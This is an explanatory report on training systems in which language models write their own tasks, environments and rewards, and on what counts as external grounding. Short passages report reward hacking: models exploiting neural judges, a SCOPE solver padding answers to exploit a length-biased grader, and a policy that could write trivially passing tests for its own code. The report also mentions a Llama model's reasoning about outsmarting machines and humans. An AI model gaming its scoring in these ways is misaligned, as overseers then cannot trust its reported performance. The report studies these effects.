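# Can AI training systems generate their own tasks, environments and rewards, and what counts as external grounding?

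## What does a training system need, and who supplies it?

A training system for a language model consists of the model, the problems it practices on, the software in which its answers run, and the procedure that scores them. People usually supply nearly all of this. In a growing number of research systems, a model does some of the work by writing practice problems, programming the environments in which they run, or scoring its own answers. The motive is mostly scale. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this work, argues that direct human supervision cannot keep pace with the volume and complexity of what models now generate during training.

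In the early 1980s, before language models, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO generated and rewrote its own problem-solving rules. But *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and pruned the unproductive rules by hand. Modern systems also divide the work of generating candidates and judging them between program and person, though each system divides it differently.

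### One task from start to finish

A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text, including program code, but pretraining doesn't run the code to check whether it works.

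Reinforcement learning adds that step. Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. The model is now the *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The *task* is the instruction plus whatever is needed to judge the answer, which here is three tests: [4, 9, 7] should give 7, [5, 5, 3] should give 3, and [8, 1, 8, 6] should give 6. The *execution context*, or environment, is the program that runs the answer and responds to it. Here, this is a Python interpreter in a sandbox, which is isolated so that faulty code does no harm. The *verifier* runs the function on the three lists and compares the results with the expected answers. This comparison determines the *reward*, which is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

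Suppose the policy writes a function that sorts the list and returns the next-to-last item. The function passes the first test but returns 5 for [5, 5, 3], so it earns 0. Training on tasks that a fixed procedure can check in this way is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the simplest case, the policy gives a single answer. A software agent may instead act many times in one execution context before it receives any reward, for example by editing a file, reading the error message and editing again.

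Formal definitions usually place the reward inside the environment, as Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) do in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*. Separating the two is more useful for tracing who supplies each, because one party may build the interpreter while another writes the tests that determine the reward.

### Why a solved task stops teaching

A reward of 1 means little until one knows how often the policy earns it. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), commonly trains a second network, comparable in size to the policy, to estimate the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the second network. DeepSeek's researchers introduced it in their DeepSeekMath paper, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). GRPO samples several answers to the same task and measures each against the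 rest of its group:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

For the coding task, the policy might write eight functions, of which six make the sorting mistake and two remove the duplicates first and pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct function gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each faulty one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct functions and lowers it for those in the faulty ones, in proportion to these numbers, while a clipping rule discourages large changes. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the signal does not show which line mishandled the duplicates.

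The same arithmetic for other success rates gives:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each faulty answer | Sum of all advantages, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.9 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that dividing by the standard deviation introduces a bias, making individual advantages larger on tasks that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Summed over the group, though, their effect on the policy is strongest when half the answers pass. It is zero when all pass or all fail, because every reward then equals the mean. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero in these cases. Some versions of GRPO also include a penalty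 that keeps the policy close to a reference copy. This penalty can still change the weights when the advantages are zero, but it contains no information about the task. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy-update rules, notes more generally that the estimate is only as informative as the group's size and the diversity of its rewards allow.

Weak tests can also leave the system without a training signal. If [4, 9, 7] were the only test, all eight functions would pass, all eight advantages would be zero, and training would not correct the sorting mistake.

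Whether a task counts as "always failed" depends on how many answers the algorithm samples. A policy that solves a task once in a hundred attempts will fail all of 16 attempts about 85% of the time, but all of 256 only about 8% of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) therefore draws more samples for harder tasks. More samples don't help if the policy has no chance of solving the task.

As training succeeds, more tasks become too easy to be informative. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports a steady rise in the share of tasks on which every sampled answer was correct. The developers responded by sampling until each batch held only tasks with some correct and some incorrect answers. When they added this filter to four earlier changes to GRPO, the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition,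 rose from 42% to 50%. Such a filter discards uninformative tasks but doesn't create new ones. The DAPO training set holds 17,000 problems and each batch takes 512, so one pass through the set lasts about 33 batches.

This is why researchers are interested in a continuing supply of new tasks. According to Li and colleagues, a dataset's difficulty stays fixed while the model's proficiency changes, so material that is too advanced can destabilise training and material that has become easy is less and less useful. A large enough fixed collection can still improve a model a great deal, as the next example shows, and the shortage appears only once most of the collection has become too easy for the policy.

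### The parts, and who supplies them

Eight parts are enough to describe the systems in this field. The table lists them for ordinary RLVR and for AlphaZero, the game-playing program that DeepMind presented in 2017. The RLVR column draws on DAPO and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

| Part | What it is | Ordinary RLVR | AlphaZero |
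|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The state of the model when this training starts | A pretrained base model | Random numbers |
| Seeds | Starting examples from which a system generates more | None | None |
| Source material | Content from which tasks come | Competition sites and other web pages | None |
| Tasks | Problems, with what the judging requires | Collected questions with answers or tests | Positions from games against itself |
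| Execution context | The program that responds to actions | A compiler for code; little beyond the prompt for mathematics | A simulator of the game, built on its rules |
| Reward | The number the algorithm learns from | A match with the stored answer, or passing tests | −1, 0 or +1 at the end of a game |
| Admission gate | The filter on which tasks enter training | People's selection; in DAPO also the pass rate | None |
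| Final evaluation | The measure of success after training | Human examinations such as AIME | Matches against other programs |

DeepSeek trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with GRPO for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. Training went through the question set 1.6 times, which implies a set of roughly 208,000 questions. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company describes this as "self-evolution" through pure reinforcement learning, which is fair in the sense that no person wrote out the reasoning for the model to imitate. The model generated its own solutions, but not the questions, stored answers, compiler or test cases. DeepSeek also chose not to use a neural network as a judge on reasoning tasks, because it had found that a model learns to exploit such judges during large-scale training.

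The admission gate depends less on humans than the rest does. DAPO's developers wrote the rule, but which problems pass depends on the policy's own success rate. The developers also had a language model rewrite questions so that every answer was an integer. For example, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c. So even this conventional pipeline includes some task content written by a model.

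AlphaZero supplies much more of what its training needs. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained separate networks for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Before each move, a search guided by the network simulates 800 continuations and produces improved move probabilities. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the result. Training then moves the network's move probabilities closer to those from the search and its estimate closer to the actual result. The updated network plays the next games.

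During training the system played 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go against itself, and it used no human games. Its opponent improved at the same rate as it did, so the difficulty kept up without anyone adjusting it. The finished chess program lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, then among the strongest chess engines.

Silver and colleagues give a short, complete list of what people supplied to AlphaZero. They provided the rules, which AlphaZero used to simulate positions, recognise the end of a game and score it. They also provided a network layout matched to the grid of the board, the typical number of legal moves (used to scale the randomness in exploration), and a maximum game length, beyond which chess and shogi games counted as draws. The learning depends on these inputs. Half of the training target, the search probabilities, comes partly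 from the network's own estimates. The other half is the result of the game, which AlphaZero scores by the rules, whatever the network estimated.

The same rule scores every chess game, but tests written for one programming task, such as finding the second-largest number, can't score the next one. Yang and colleagues note that RLVR therefore scores answers automatically only once a task has a reference answer or a test, and each new task needs its own. A language model that imitated AlphaZero would therefore have to create a way to judge each task along with the task itself, or find a rule general enough to cover them all.

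### New tasks or new environments

AlphaZero generated its own games but never changed the rules. In a later project, *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), researchers changed the rules of chess and trained AlphaZero on the variants to see what kind of play resulted.

Yang and colleagues base their account of self-generated experience on the same distinction. Some methods change the distribution of tasks but leave the environment fixed. A model might follow the coding task with a harder one, such as returning the third-smallest even number, and the same Python interpreter would run the solutions to both. Absolute Zero, a 2025 system in which one model both writes and solves coding tasks, has a fixed environment in this sense. Other methods construct the environment, including its possible states and how actions change them. A model might write a small online shop with a database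 of orders and functions for searching and refunding them. A model can then carry out the instruction "refund the duplicate order" in that shop, and a program can check the database to see whether the refund went through.

New tasks can use only the tools and states that the environment already has, however inventive the model that writes them. A new environment built around a fixed set of tasks gives the model only those tasks to practise. The survey concludes that neither approach alone yields a continuing stream of both tasks and places to carry them out. It reserves the term "integrated experience generation" for pipelines that keep producing tasks, records of what the model did, and rewards. Which shortage matters more depends on the domain. Agents that use tools over many steps often lack a reliable interactive world more than they lack questions, which are comparatively easy to write.

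Tests make the two routes harder to distinguish. CURE trains a model to write programs and their tests together, and the survey describes its "effective verification environment" as changing with the model. Listing the parts separately removes the ambiguity. The tests, which belong to CURE's reward, change during training, while the runtime, which is its execution context, stays fixed.

In their survey, Yang and colleagues deliberately classify systems by what people must keep supplying for learning to continue, and set aside where the data, tools and rules originally came from. An integrated pipeline may still draw on seed examples, a collection of documents or a live application, all of which they accept as sources of external grounding. Pretraining, which people completed before the loop began, does not affect how a system is classified.

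## What would make a learning signal external?

Some researchers define external grounding differently from Yang and colleagues. A proof checker, for example, is inside the system under one published definition and external under another, although it does the same job in both cases.

### A boundary around the system or around the model

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, starts from a *closed system*, which has no inputs or outputs. An *agent* learns inside the system, and an *observer* outside it assesses how well the agent performs. Because nothing enters the system, the observer's judgement cannot reach the agent. The agent has to learn instead from a *proxy* inside the system, such as a reward function, a stored set of preferences or a model that acts as a critic. The proxy's feedback may not match the observer's judgement. Schaul sets three conditions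 for improvement in a closed system, and one of them includes the requirement that the two match.

His example is a system that looks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. The system contains the agent, a program such as Lean that checks formal proofs, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and a list of intermediate results that the agent extends as it works. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each newly verified proof of a statement in the collection. The observer checks only whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has appeared. The agent could collect many rewards without getting closer to that proof.

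AlphaZero fits this definition. The rules of chess are inside the system, the result of each game is the proxy, and the matches against Stockfish belong to the observer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero arguably fits it too. Once the developers have loaded the questions, the stored answers and the compiler, a training run needs nothing more from outside, and AIME measures the result. A closed system can therefore contain a great deal of human work, as long as it was there at the start. The observer, however, has to stay outside. If developers compare AIME scores during training and keep the best version of the model, AIME is helping to select the model as well as measuring it.

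He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, divide rewards for which nobody supplies correct answers into intrinsic and external. An intrinsic reward comes only from the model, for example from its confidence or from the agreement among several of its answers. An external reward comes from something else, such as ordinary text, where the actual next word shows whether a prediction was right. It can also come from a procedure that checks an answer more easily than a model can find one. For example, finding the integral of a function is often hard, but a program can test a proposed integral by evaluating it at sample points. The proof checker Lean is another such procedure. He, Zuo and colleagues stress that compilers and proof checkers work independently of the model's internal state, so they don't become less reliable as the model improves.

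Lean is therefore inside Schaul's system but external to the model. The two papers don't contradict each other, because Schaul's definition is about whether anything new enters during training, while the classification by He and colleagues is about whether the score depends on the model.

Ren and colleagues use almost the same words for a different distinction. They call a signal intrinsic if the agent generates the training examples or evaluates its own work, and extrinsic if it comes from interaction with an environment. The two schemes classify LADDER, a 2025 system for learning mathematical integration, differently. Ren and colleagues classify it as intrinsic because the model breaks hard problems into easier ones and so writes its own curriculum. He and colleagues classify it as external because a numerical check scores the answers. Both can be right, since the first classification describes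 LADDER's tasks and the second describes its reward.

### Four tests

"External" can thus refer to several properties, which an input may have in any combination, and four tests distinguish them. The authors discussed here state or imply each test, but this report is responsible for grouping the four together.

*Origin* is who or what made the input: people, the policy, another model, or the physical world through an instrument. He et al. use this test when they define their subject as training with rewards that need no human effort. Origin is usually easy to establish, but human authorship is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful signal. Zenil (2026) points out in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* that a sensor reading, a failed experiment or a proof checker can also supply outside information.

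A learning signal is *independent* if the policy cannot change the reference answer or the score except by answering better. He and colleagues state this test most clearly, but they apply it loosely in one case, counting self-verification, in which a model checks its own solutions, as an external method. A self-verification reward is independent only if something other than the model decides whether the checking was right.

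A judge can also be independent and still easy to exploit. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model writes open-ended tasks from documents and another answers them. A frozen copy of the initial model, which training can't alter, writes the grading criteria and grades the answers. But this judge tended to give longer answers better grades, so the answering model wrote longer and longer ones until the developers added a penalty for length.

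*Information* asks whether the signal says anything about the target that the weights do not already hold. Kwan and colleagues come closest to stating this test formally. They use mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a document d, a task q that a model writes from it, and a list of grading criteria G, they require:

I(q; d) > 0 and I(G; d | q) > 0

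The first condition means the task depends on the document. The second means the grading criteria also depend on it, in ways the task alone doesn't reveal. For example, if the task is to explain why a bridge closed, the criteria might require a cause that the document gives but the task doesn't mention, so the answering model has to find it.

However, neither formula includes the answering model's weights. If the model already memorised the document during pretraining, both conditions can hold even though the model learns nothing from the document. This matters for SCOPE because its documents come from English Wikipedia, which is commonly used in pretraining. A full test would measure what the criteria add given both the task and the weights.

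*Contact* requires something outside to respond to the model's actions. This test comes from Ren and colleagues, who define extrinsic experience by "what happens after the agent acts". A stored answer key can pass the other three tests but fail this one, because it stays the same whatever the model does. Ren and colleagues accept real, sandboxed and rule-based settings as grounded environments. They treat a learned world model, which predicts an environment's responses, as a proxy because it may predict plausible events that would never happen.

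### A Python interpreter and a majority vote

Suppose the task is to predict what a short program returns for the input [5, 5, 3]. The program removes duplicates from the list, sorts it and returns the next-to-last item. Of the policy's eight answers, six are 5 and two are 3.

A Python interpreter runs the program and returns 3. If GRPO uses 3 as the reference, each of the two correct answers gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the six wrong answers, all of them 5, gets −0.58. If a majority vote sets the reference instead, it becomes 5. Each wrong answer then gets +0.58 and each correct one −1.73, so the update makes the mistake more likely.

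| Test | Python interpreter | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | People wrote the interpreter, but the policy may have written the program it runs | Every vote comes from the policy |
| Independence | Yes, for a given program and input | No: if the answers change, the reference can change |
| Information | Yes about computation, no about the physical world | Only about which answer the policy prefers |
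| Contact | Yes, if a sandbox counts as outside | No: a program only counts the answers |

The interpreter's results depend on how a system uses it. In Absolute Zero, the model writes the task, which consists of a program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program to produce the reference answer. The interpreter's independence from the policy is also limited. A policy can't change what a given program returns, but if it selects the programs, it can select easy ones. If it also writes the tests for its own code, it can write tests that any function would pass, and the score would then mean very little even though the interpreter ran the tests correctly.

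The information test is harder to apply, because the program, the input and the rules of Python completely determine the output. Even if a model learned those rules in pretraining, running the code can give it a result that its weights may imply but that it can't reliably work out by itself. Zenil's distinction between the information that data contain and the part that a learner can extract with limited computation explains why this counts as a gain. In a simplified version of his example, a row of eight digits holds a single 1, at an unknown position, and seven 0s. The whole row identifies the position, which provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A learner that can inspect only the first four digits finds the 1 half the time, gaining 3 bits. Otherwise it rules out half the positions and gains 1 bit, so it gains 2 bits on average. A learner that can inspect more digits gains more on average from the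 same row.

Running code doesn't add observations of the world. An interpreter can simulate a falling ball with gravity set to 8.9 or 9.8 metres per second squared, and both outputs will follow correctly from the code. Only a measurement can show that 8.9 is wrong for the Earth's surface. Zenil makes the same point more generally, that computation can expose consequences of existing evidence, whereas observation and experiment change the evidence. Facts about computation are much of what a model needs to learn for programming, but in physics or medicine the interpreter helps only as far as the code already matches the world.

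By the same reasoning, a majority vote gives some information. Counting eight answers gives some indication of which answer the policy gives most often, which a single answer does not show. The count thus reveals something implicit in the weights, much as execution does. But it reveals the policy's preference, and the count cannot correct that preference when it is wrong. He et al. conclude that intrinsic rewards are limited by what the model already knows.

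The word "grounding" has an older use, in the question of how words get their meaning, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem in 1990. If a dictionary defines every word only with other words, something else has to connect at least some of them to things. Han, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, recount Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument that a system trained only on the form of language cannot genuinely understand it. Schaul, by contrast, follows the philosopher David Chalmers in suggesting that language may be enough for thinking, without input from the senses. Han and colleagues treat the lack of sensory experience and the lack of an outside check on learning as separate weaknesses, and a system can have one without the other. A theorem prover that learns from Lean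 has a dependable outside check even if none of its symbols connects to anything it has seen or touched. A robot with cameras has sensory input, but if its only reward is its own confidence, that reward is intrinsic. As a question about training, external grounding concerns whether there is an outside check.

### Why the share of outside data is a poor measure

It would be convenient to measure grounding by the percentage of training data that comes from outside. An earlier version of Zenil's paper did this, and claimed to prove that training inevitably degenerates as the percentage approaches zero. The current version rejects the inference. It includes a simple model in which each round of training mixes a fixed outside distribution with the model's own:

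Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

Here P is the outside distribution, Qₜ is the model's distribution after t rounds, and αₜ is the outside share in the next round. Each round multiplies the difference between Qₜ and P by 1 − αₜ, so the fraction of the original difference remaining is the product of these factors over all rounds.

If the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the fraction of the initial difference that remains after t rounds is 1/(t + 1). After 99 rounds, the outside share and the remaining difference have both fallen to 1%, and the difference keeps shrinking towards zero. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the remaining fraction never falls below one half. Both sequences of shares approach zero, but the difference disappears in the limit only when the sum of the shares grows without bound, as it does in the first sequence. The model is idealised because each successor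 reproduces the mixture exactly. Real training uses finite samples, which introduce noise, and Zenil adds a further condition to keep that noise small.

Even a cumulative share leaves out much of what can ground a system, because many outside checks aren't samples. None of AlphaZero's training games came from people, but the rules of the game determined every result. Zenil gives two more examples. A model may write all its candidate proofs while a proof checker rejects the invalid ones, or write all its candidate programs while a benchmark measures how fast they run. In both cases, the human share of the data could approach zero and the policy still wouldn't decide what counts as success. By this argument, stable rules can ground a training loop even when all its data are generated.

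The argument works best where a rule captures the whole goal, as the result of a game does in chess. Zenil concedes that open-ended scientific discovery is harder. A system investigating an unfamiliar process has to help choose the measurements and experiments used to judge its own hypotheses, so it has no fixed rule at the start.

The measure can also mislead in the other direction, because adding outside data doesn't guarantee better training. Zenil notes that a large collection of real data corrects little if it repeats what the model already represents. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) provides a measured case in which a small outside share failed to help. It describes an experiment that repeatedly trained a code model on generated programs and compared its score after five rounds with its initial score:

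| Training data | Accepted programs that passed an execution check | Score after five rounds ÷ initial score |
|---|---|---|
| Generated programs, unfiltered | 34.6% | 0.364 |
| Generated programs, filtered by execution | 89.4% | 0.247 |
| The same filter, with 5% fresh verified data | 89.8% | 0.180 |

The run with 250 fresh verified examples among 5,000 retained less than the other two. This counts against treating 5% as a safe minimum, but one comparison at one percentage can't show that fresh data are useless or establish why this run did worst. The execution filter was independent of the model and greatly improved the accepted programs by its own measure, yet the model retained less with it than without it. The filter evidently checked only part of what the model needed to preserve.

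### "Zero data" and "data-free"

Researchers' labels for their systems mostly describe origin, and they can hide differences on the other tests. The papers on Absolute Zero and R-Zero, another self-play system from 2025, both have "zero data" in their titles. Both systems do without a human-prepared set of training tasks and answers, but they start from pretrained models.

Absolute Zero gets its reference answers by running code, while R-Zero gets them from a majority vote among the solver's own answers. For this reason, He and colleagues classify the first reward as external and the second as intrinsic. Kwan and colleagues call both systems "data-free" and describe R-Zero's reward as a rule match. "Rule match" is accurate only for the last step, in which a fixed rule compares two numbers. One of those numbers comes from the vote, so the policy can still change the reference, and the reward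 fails the independence test.

Kwan and colleagues also call SCOPE data-free, although both its task writer and its solver search a collection of documents. They do not apply the term to RPG, an earlier method that also lets a model judge its own work, because RPG starts from curated prompts. So in their usage, a data-free system may read any amount of unlabelled text but may not use curated prompts, human-written reference answers, or a stronger model as a judge. Yang and colleagues would count the documents SCOPE searches as external grounding.

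The narrower meaning suits Kwan and colleagues' comparison. They test SCOPE against ordinary GRPO training on about 9,000 curated prompts to find out whether a system can manage without the prompts. SCOPE doesn't use them, but it still needs Wikipedia.

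## Can a model write its own tasks?

The idea of training one learner on questions that another invents predates language models. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in the early 2000s, in which one agent made up questions for another to answer. In the versions for language models, a *proposer* writes tasks and a *solver* answers them, and both usually start as the same pretrained model. Such a model can write endless questions, but the training system has to add a reliable answer to each one and a reward that favours questions the solver can still learn from.

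### One task from proposal to reward

Absolute Zero builds its tasks from triplets of a program, an input, and the output that the program returns for that input. It makes a task by hiding one part of the triplet. In a *deduction* task, the solver predicts the output. In an *abduction* task, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that produces that output. In an *induction* task, it has to write the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

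Suppose the system needs a new deduction task. It picks a few earlier triplets at random from a buffer, its store of past tasks, and shows them to the model with an instruction to write something different. (The developers supplied one trivial program to start the buffer.) Suppose the model responds with the input [5, 5, 3] and the duplicate-removing program from the earlier comparison of an interpreter with a majority vote:

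```
def f(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))[-2]
```

Python runs the program and records the output, 3. If the model had chosen [5, 5, 5], only one distinct number would have been left, the program would have crashed, and the system would have rejected the proposal. The system also rejects programs that use certain risky packages, and it runs each program a second time to check whether the output is the same. Two runs are a weak test, because a program that gives a different output once in a hundred runs will pass about 98% of the time.

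The system then has the solver attempt the task several times to estimate its difficulty. If two of eight answers are right, the success rate is 0.25 and the proposal earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. In the solver's own training, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer in the right format earns −0.5, and a badly formatted one earns −1. A proposal that fails Python's checks also counts as badly formatted. A valid triplet stays in the buffer whatever its reward, so admission depends only on validity. When the model writes too few valid tasks to fill a batch, older ones from the buffer fill the remaining places.

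Each update of the shared weights uses the rewards from both roles. Absolute Zero compares each reward with the average for the same role and task type across the whole batch, which makes six averages, whereas GRPO would compare answers to the same task. If half of a batch's deduction answers are right and the rest are wrong but well formatted, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.75, so a right answer has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. A task that the solver always fails would have no effect under GRPO, but in Absolute Zero it still changes the weights by making those wrong answers less likely.

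The other two task types need slightly different checks. For abduction, [8, 3] is as good an answer as [5, 5, 3] because both give the same output, so the system runs the program on the solver's input and compares the outputs. For induction, the proposer takes a program from the buffer and writes new inputs and a short description for it. Python then computes the outputs. The solver sees the description and half of the input-output pairs, and must write a program that also reproduces the hidden half. This rules out a program that only lists the examples.

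A deduction task can't have a wrong answer key, because whatever the program returns is correct by definition. But in an induction task, the system doesn't constrain the description, so a misleading one could steer the solver away from the right program. The proposer's reward is also less independent than the solver's, because it depends on how well the same model solves the task.

### Rewarding the right difficulty

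Zhao and colleagues give the proposer nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise one minus the success rate. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, chose a different curve. Their system trains two separate copies of a base model in alternation, and both work on mathematics questions. If p is the share of the solver's answers that match their majority vote, the proposer's reward is:

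1 − 2 × |p − ½|

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, go further and make the two roles direct opponents. One model plays both, under different prompts. If R(q, a) is the reward for answer a to query q, the game is:

min over proposers, max over solvers, of the expected R(q, a)

The proposer's reward is simply the solver's average reward with the sign reversed. Kuba and colleagues apply this to open-ended instructions, which a separately trained reward model scores, but it is easiest to compare the three rules on tasks with a score of 0 or 1:

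| Successes in 8 tries | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Language Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

R-Zero has no entry in the first row because at least one answer always matches the most common one. Its reward peaks when four of the eight answers match, which is also where a GRPO solver gets the strongest signal. In the minimax game, the proposer does best by setting a task that the solver always fails, even if nobody could do it. AlphaZero's self-play is also a contest, but the rules of chess prevent a player from winning by making the position meaningless.

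Absolute Zero's rule seems to favour tasks at the very edge of the solver's ability, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. Chance explains most of the discrepancy. If the solver's true success rate is p, all eight tries fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, and the proposer then gets nothing. Its expected reward is therefore:

1 − p − (1 − p)⁸

The proposer's expected reward is about 0.53 when the solver's chance of success, p, is 1/8, 0.65 when p is 1/4, and 0.50 when p is 1/2. The reward peaks very near p = 1/4, so a proposer that learns from many such rewards should drift towards tasks that the solver gets right about one time in four. With more tries per task, the peak would move towards harder tasks.

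All three rules measure only how often the solver succeeds. A program that multiplies two twelve-digit numbers could earn a high reward in Absolute Zero because the solver seldom gets every digit right, but practicing on it might teach the solver little beyond careful arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues define the ideal reward as the expected improvement from training on a task, and the success rate is a substitute that takes less compute to measure.

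### What Absolute Zero gained

The developers trained several open models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen family, and tested them on three programming benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks written by people. The overall score is the mean of the programming average and the mathematics average. "B" stands for billions of weights.

| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
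| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

Larger Coder models gained more overall (5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, from smallest to largest) because their mathematics scores rose more, while programming gains were about the same at every size. The mathematics gains are surprising because the system trained only on code. Zhao and colleagues contrast them with the results of six models trained on human-collected programming problems, whose mathematics scores rose by only 0.65 points on average. But four of those six started from an instruction-tuned model that already scored 37.0 on mathematics, so they had less room to improve. The gap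 is smaller, though still large, for the two that started from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, as Absolute Zero's best 7B model did. They gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, compared with 15.2 for Absolute Zero.

Absolute Zero's main claim is that its 7B Coder model, which scored 50.4, beats every earlier 7B model trained by reinforcement learning without worked solutions. The previous best, Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 mathematics problems. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general Qwen2.5 7B, and Absolute Zero reached 46.8 when it started from the same model. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of that model scores 46.7. On mathematics alone, three models trained on human-collected problems scored from 41.6 to 45.8, ahead of Absolute Zero's 39.1. These results suggest that training on self-written programming tasks came close to training on tens of thousands of human-collected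 problems, and beat it only when the starting model was already good at code.

Training the proposer contributed less than one might expect. When the developers left it untrained and only prompted it for tasks, the general 7B model still reached 45.4, which is 5.6 of the 7.0 points it gained in full. R-Zero gives a mixed picture on the same question. Questions from an untrained proposer raised the mathematics average of Qwen3-8B from 48.6 to 52.1, and training the proposer added another 1.6 points. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, an untrained proposer brought only 2.4 points of a total gain of 7.4. (These are the figures in the main results table of Huang and colleagues, and their abstract gives the 4B gain as 6.5.)

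Huang and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero on their four starting models, and R-Zero scored higher on mathematics each time, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. But R-Zero had practised on mathematics questions and Absolute Zero on programs, so the test was closer to R-Zero's training. The result therefore doesn't show that a vote is a better source of answers than an interpreter.

Zhao and colleagues also saw a few disturbing chains of reasoning from Llama-3.1 8B, including one about how to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A few examples don't establish a tendency, but the reward depends only on the answer and its format, so nothing in the training would discourage such text.

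Most later systems keep the proposer and solver roles but change what the tasks are about. *Agent0* (2025) lets the solver use tools. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that search for evidence, and reports that earlier self-play methods often did poorly on open-domain questions because they lacked varied data. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a coder between the proposer and the solver. The coder turns a described scene into a program that draws it, so a vision model can practise without supplied images. *LongZero* (2026) does the same for reasoning over long texts.

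### Longer tasks in a given environment

A proposer can write a sensible task about a Python function from its code alone. But a proposer that has seen only a list of an online shop's functions may ask an agent to return an order that doesn't exist.

*Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by letting the proposer use the tools before it writes a task. For example, the proposer looks through the shop's database, then writes an instruction, a function that checks whether an agent has followed it, an example solution and three examples of failure. The system accepts the task only if the function passes the solution and rejects all three failures. The solver then attempts the accepted tasks, and training makes its successful attempts more likely.

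Both roles used Llama-3.1 8B, and the proposer stayed fixed. After the model trained on 800 of its own tasks, its average success on human-written tasks in four environments rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. An earlier method, in which the same model wrote instructions without exploring and judged the results itself, reached 12.9%. Success rose from 16.2% to 44.9% at web browsing, but only from 2.5% to 4.2% at airline bookings.

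*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) trains the proposer as well, and has it carry out each task before setting it. The proposer explores an environment that people built, declares what it intends to do, and does it. Whenever it declares a subtask finished along the way, the system saves the state of the environment as a checkpoint. The final state becomes the test of success. In one run in ALFWorld, a simulated household in text, the proposer took a plate from a cabinet, cooled it in the fridge, declared "Cool a plate" as a subtask, and put the plate back. The solver starts from the same initial state with only the written task, and a rule compares the solver's changes with the saved ones. The proposer has already reached every saved state, so the success state is always reachable, and no model has to judge the result or write a test.

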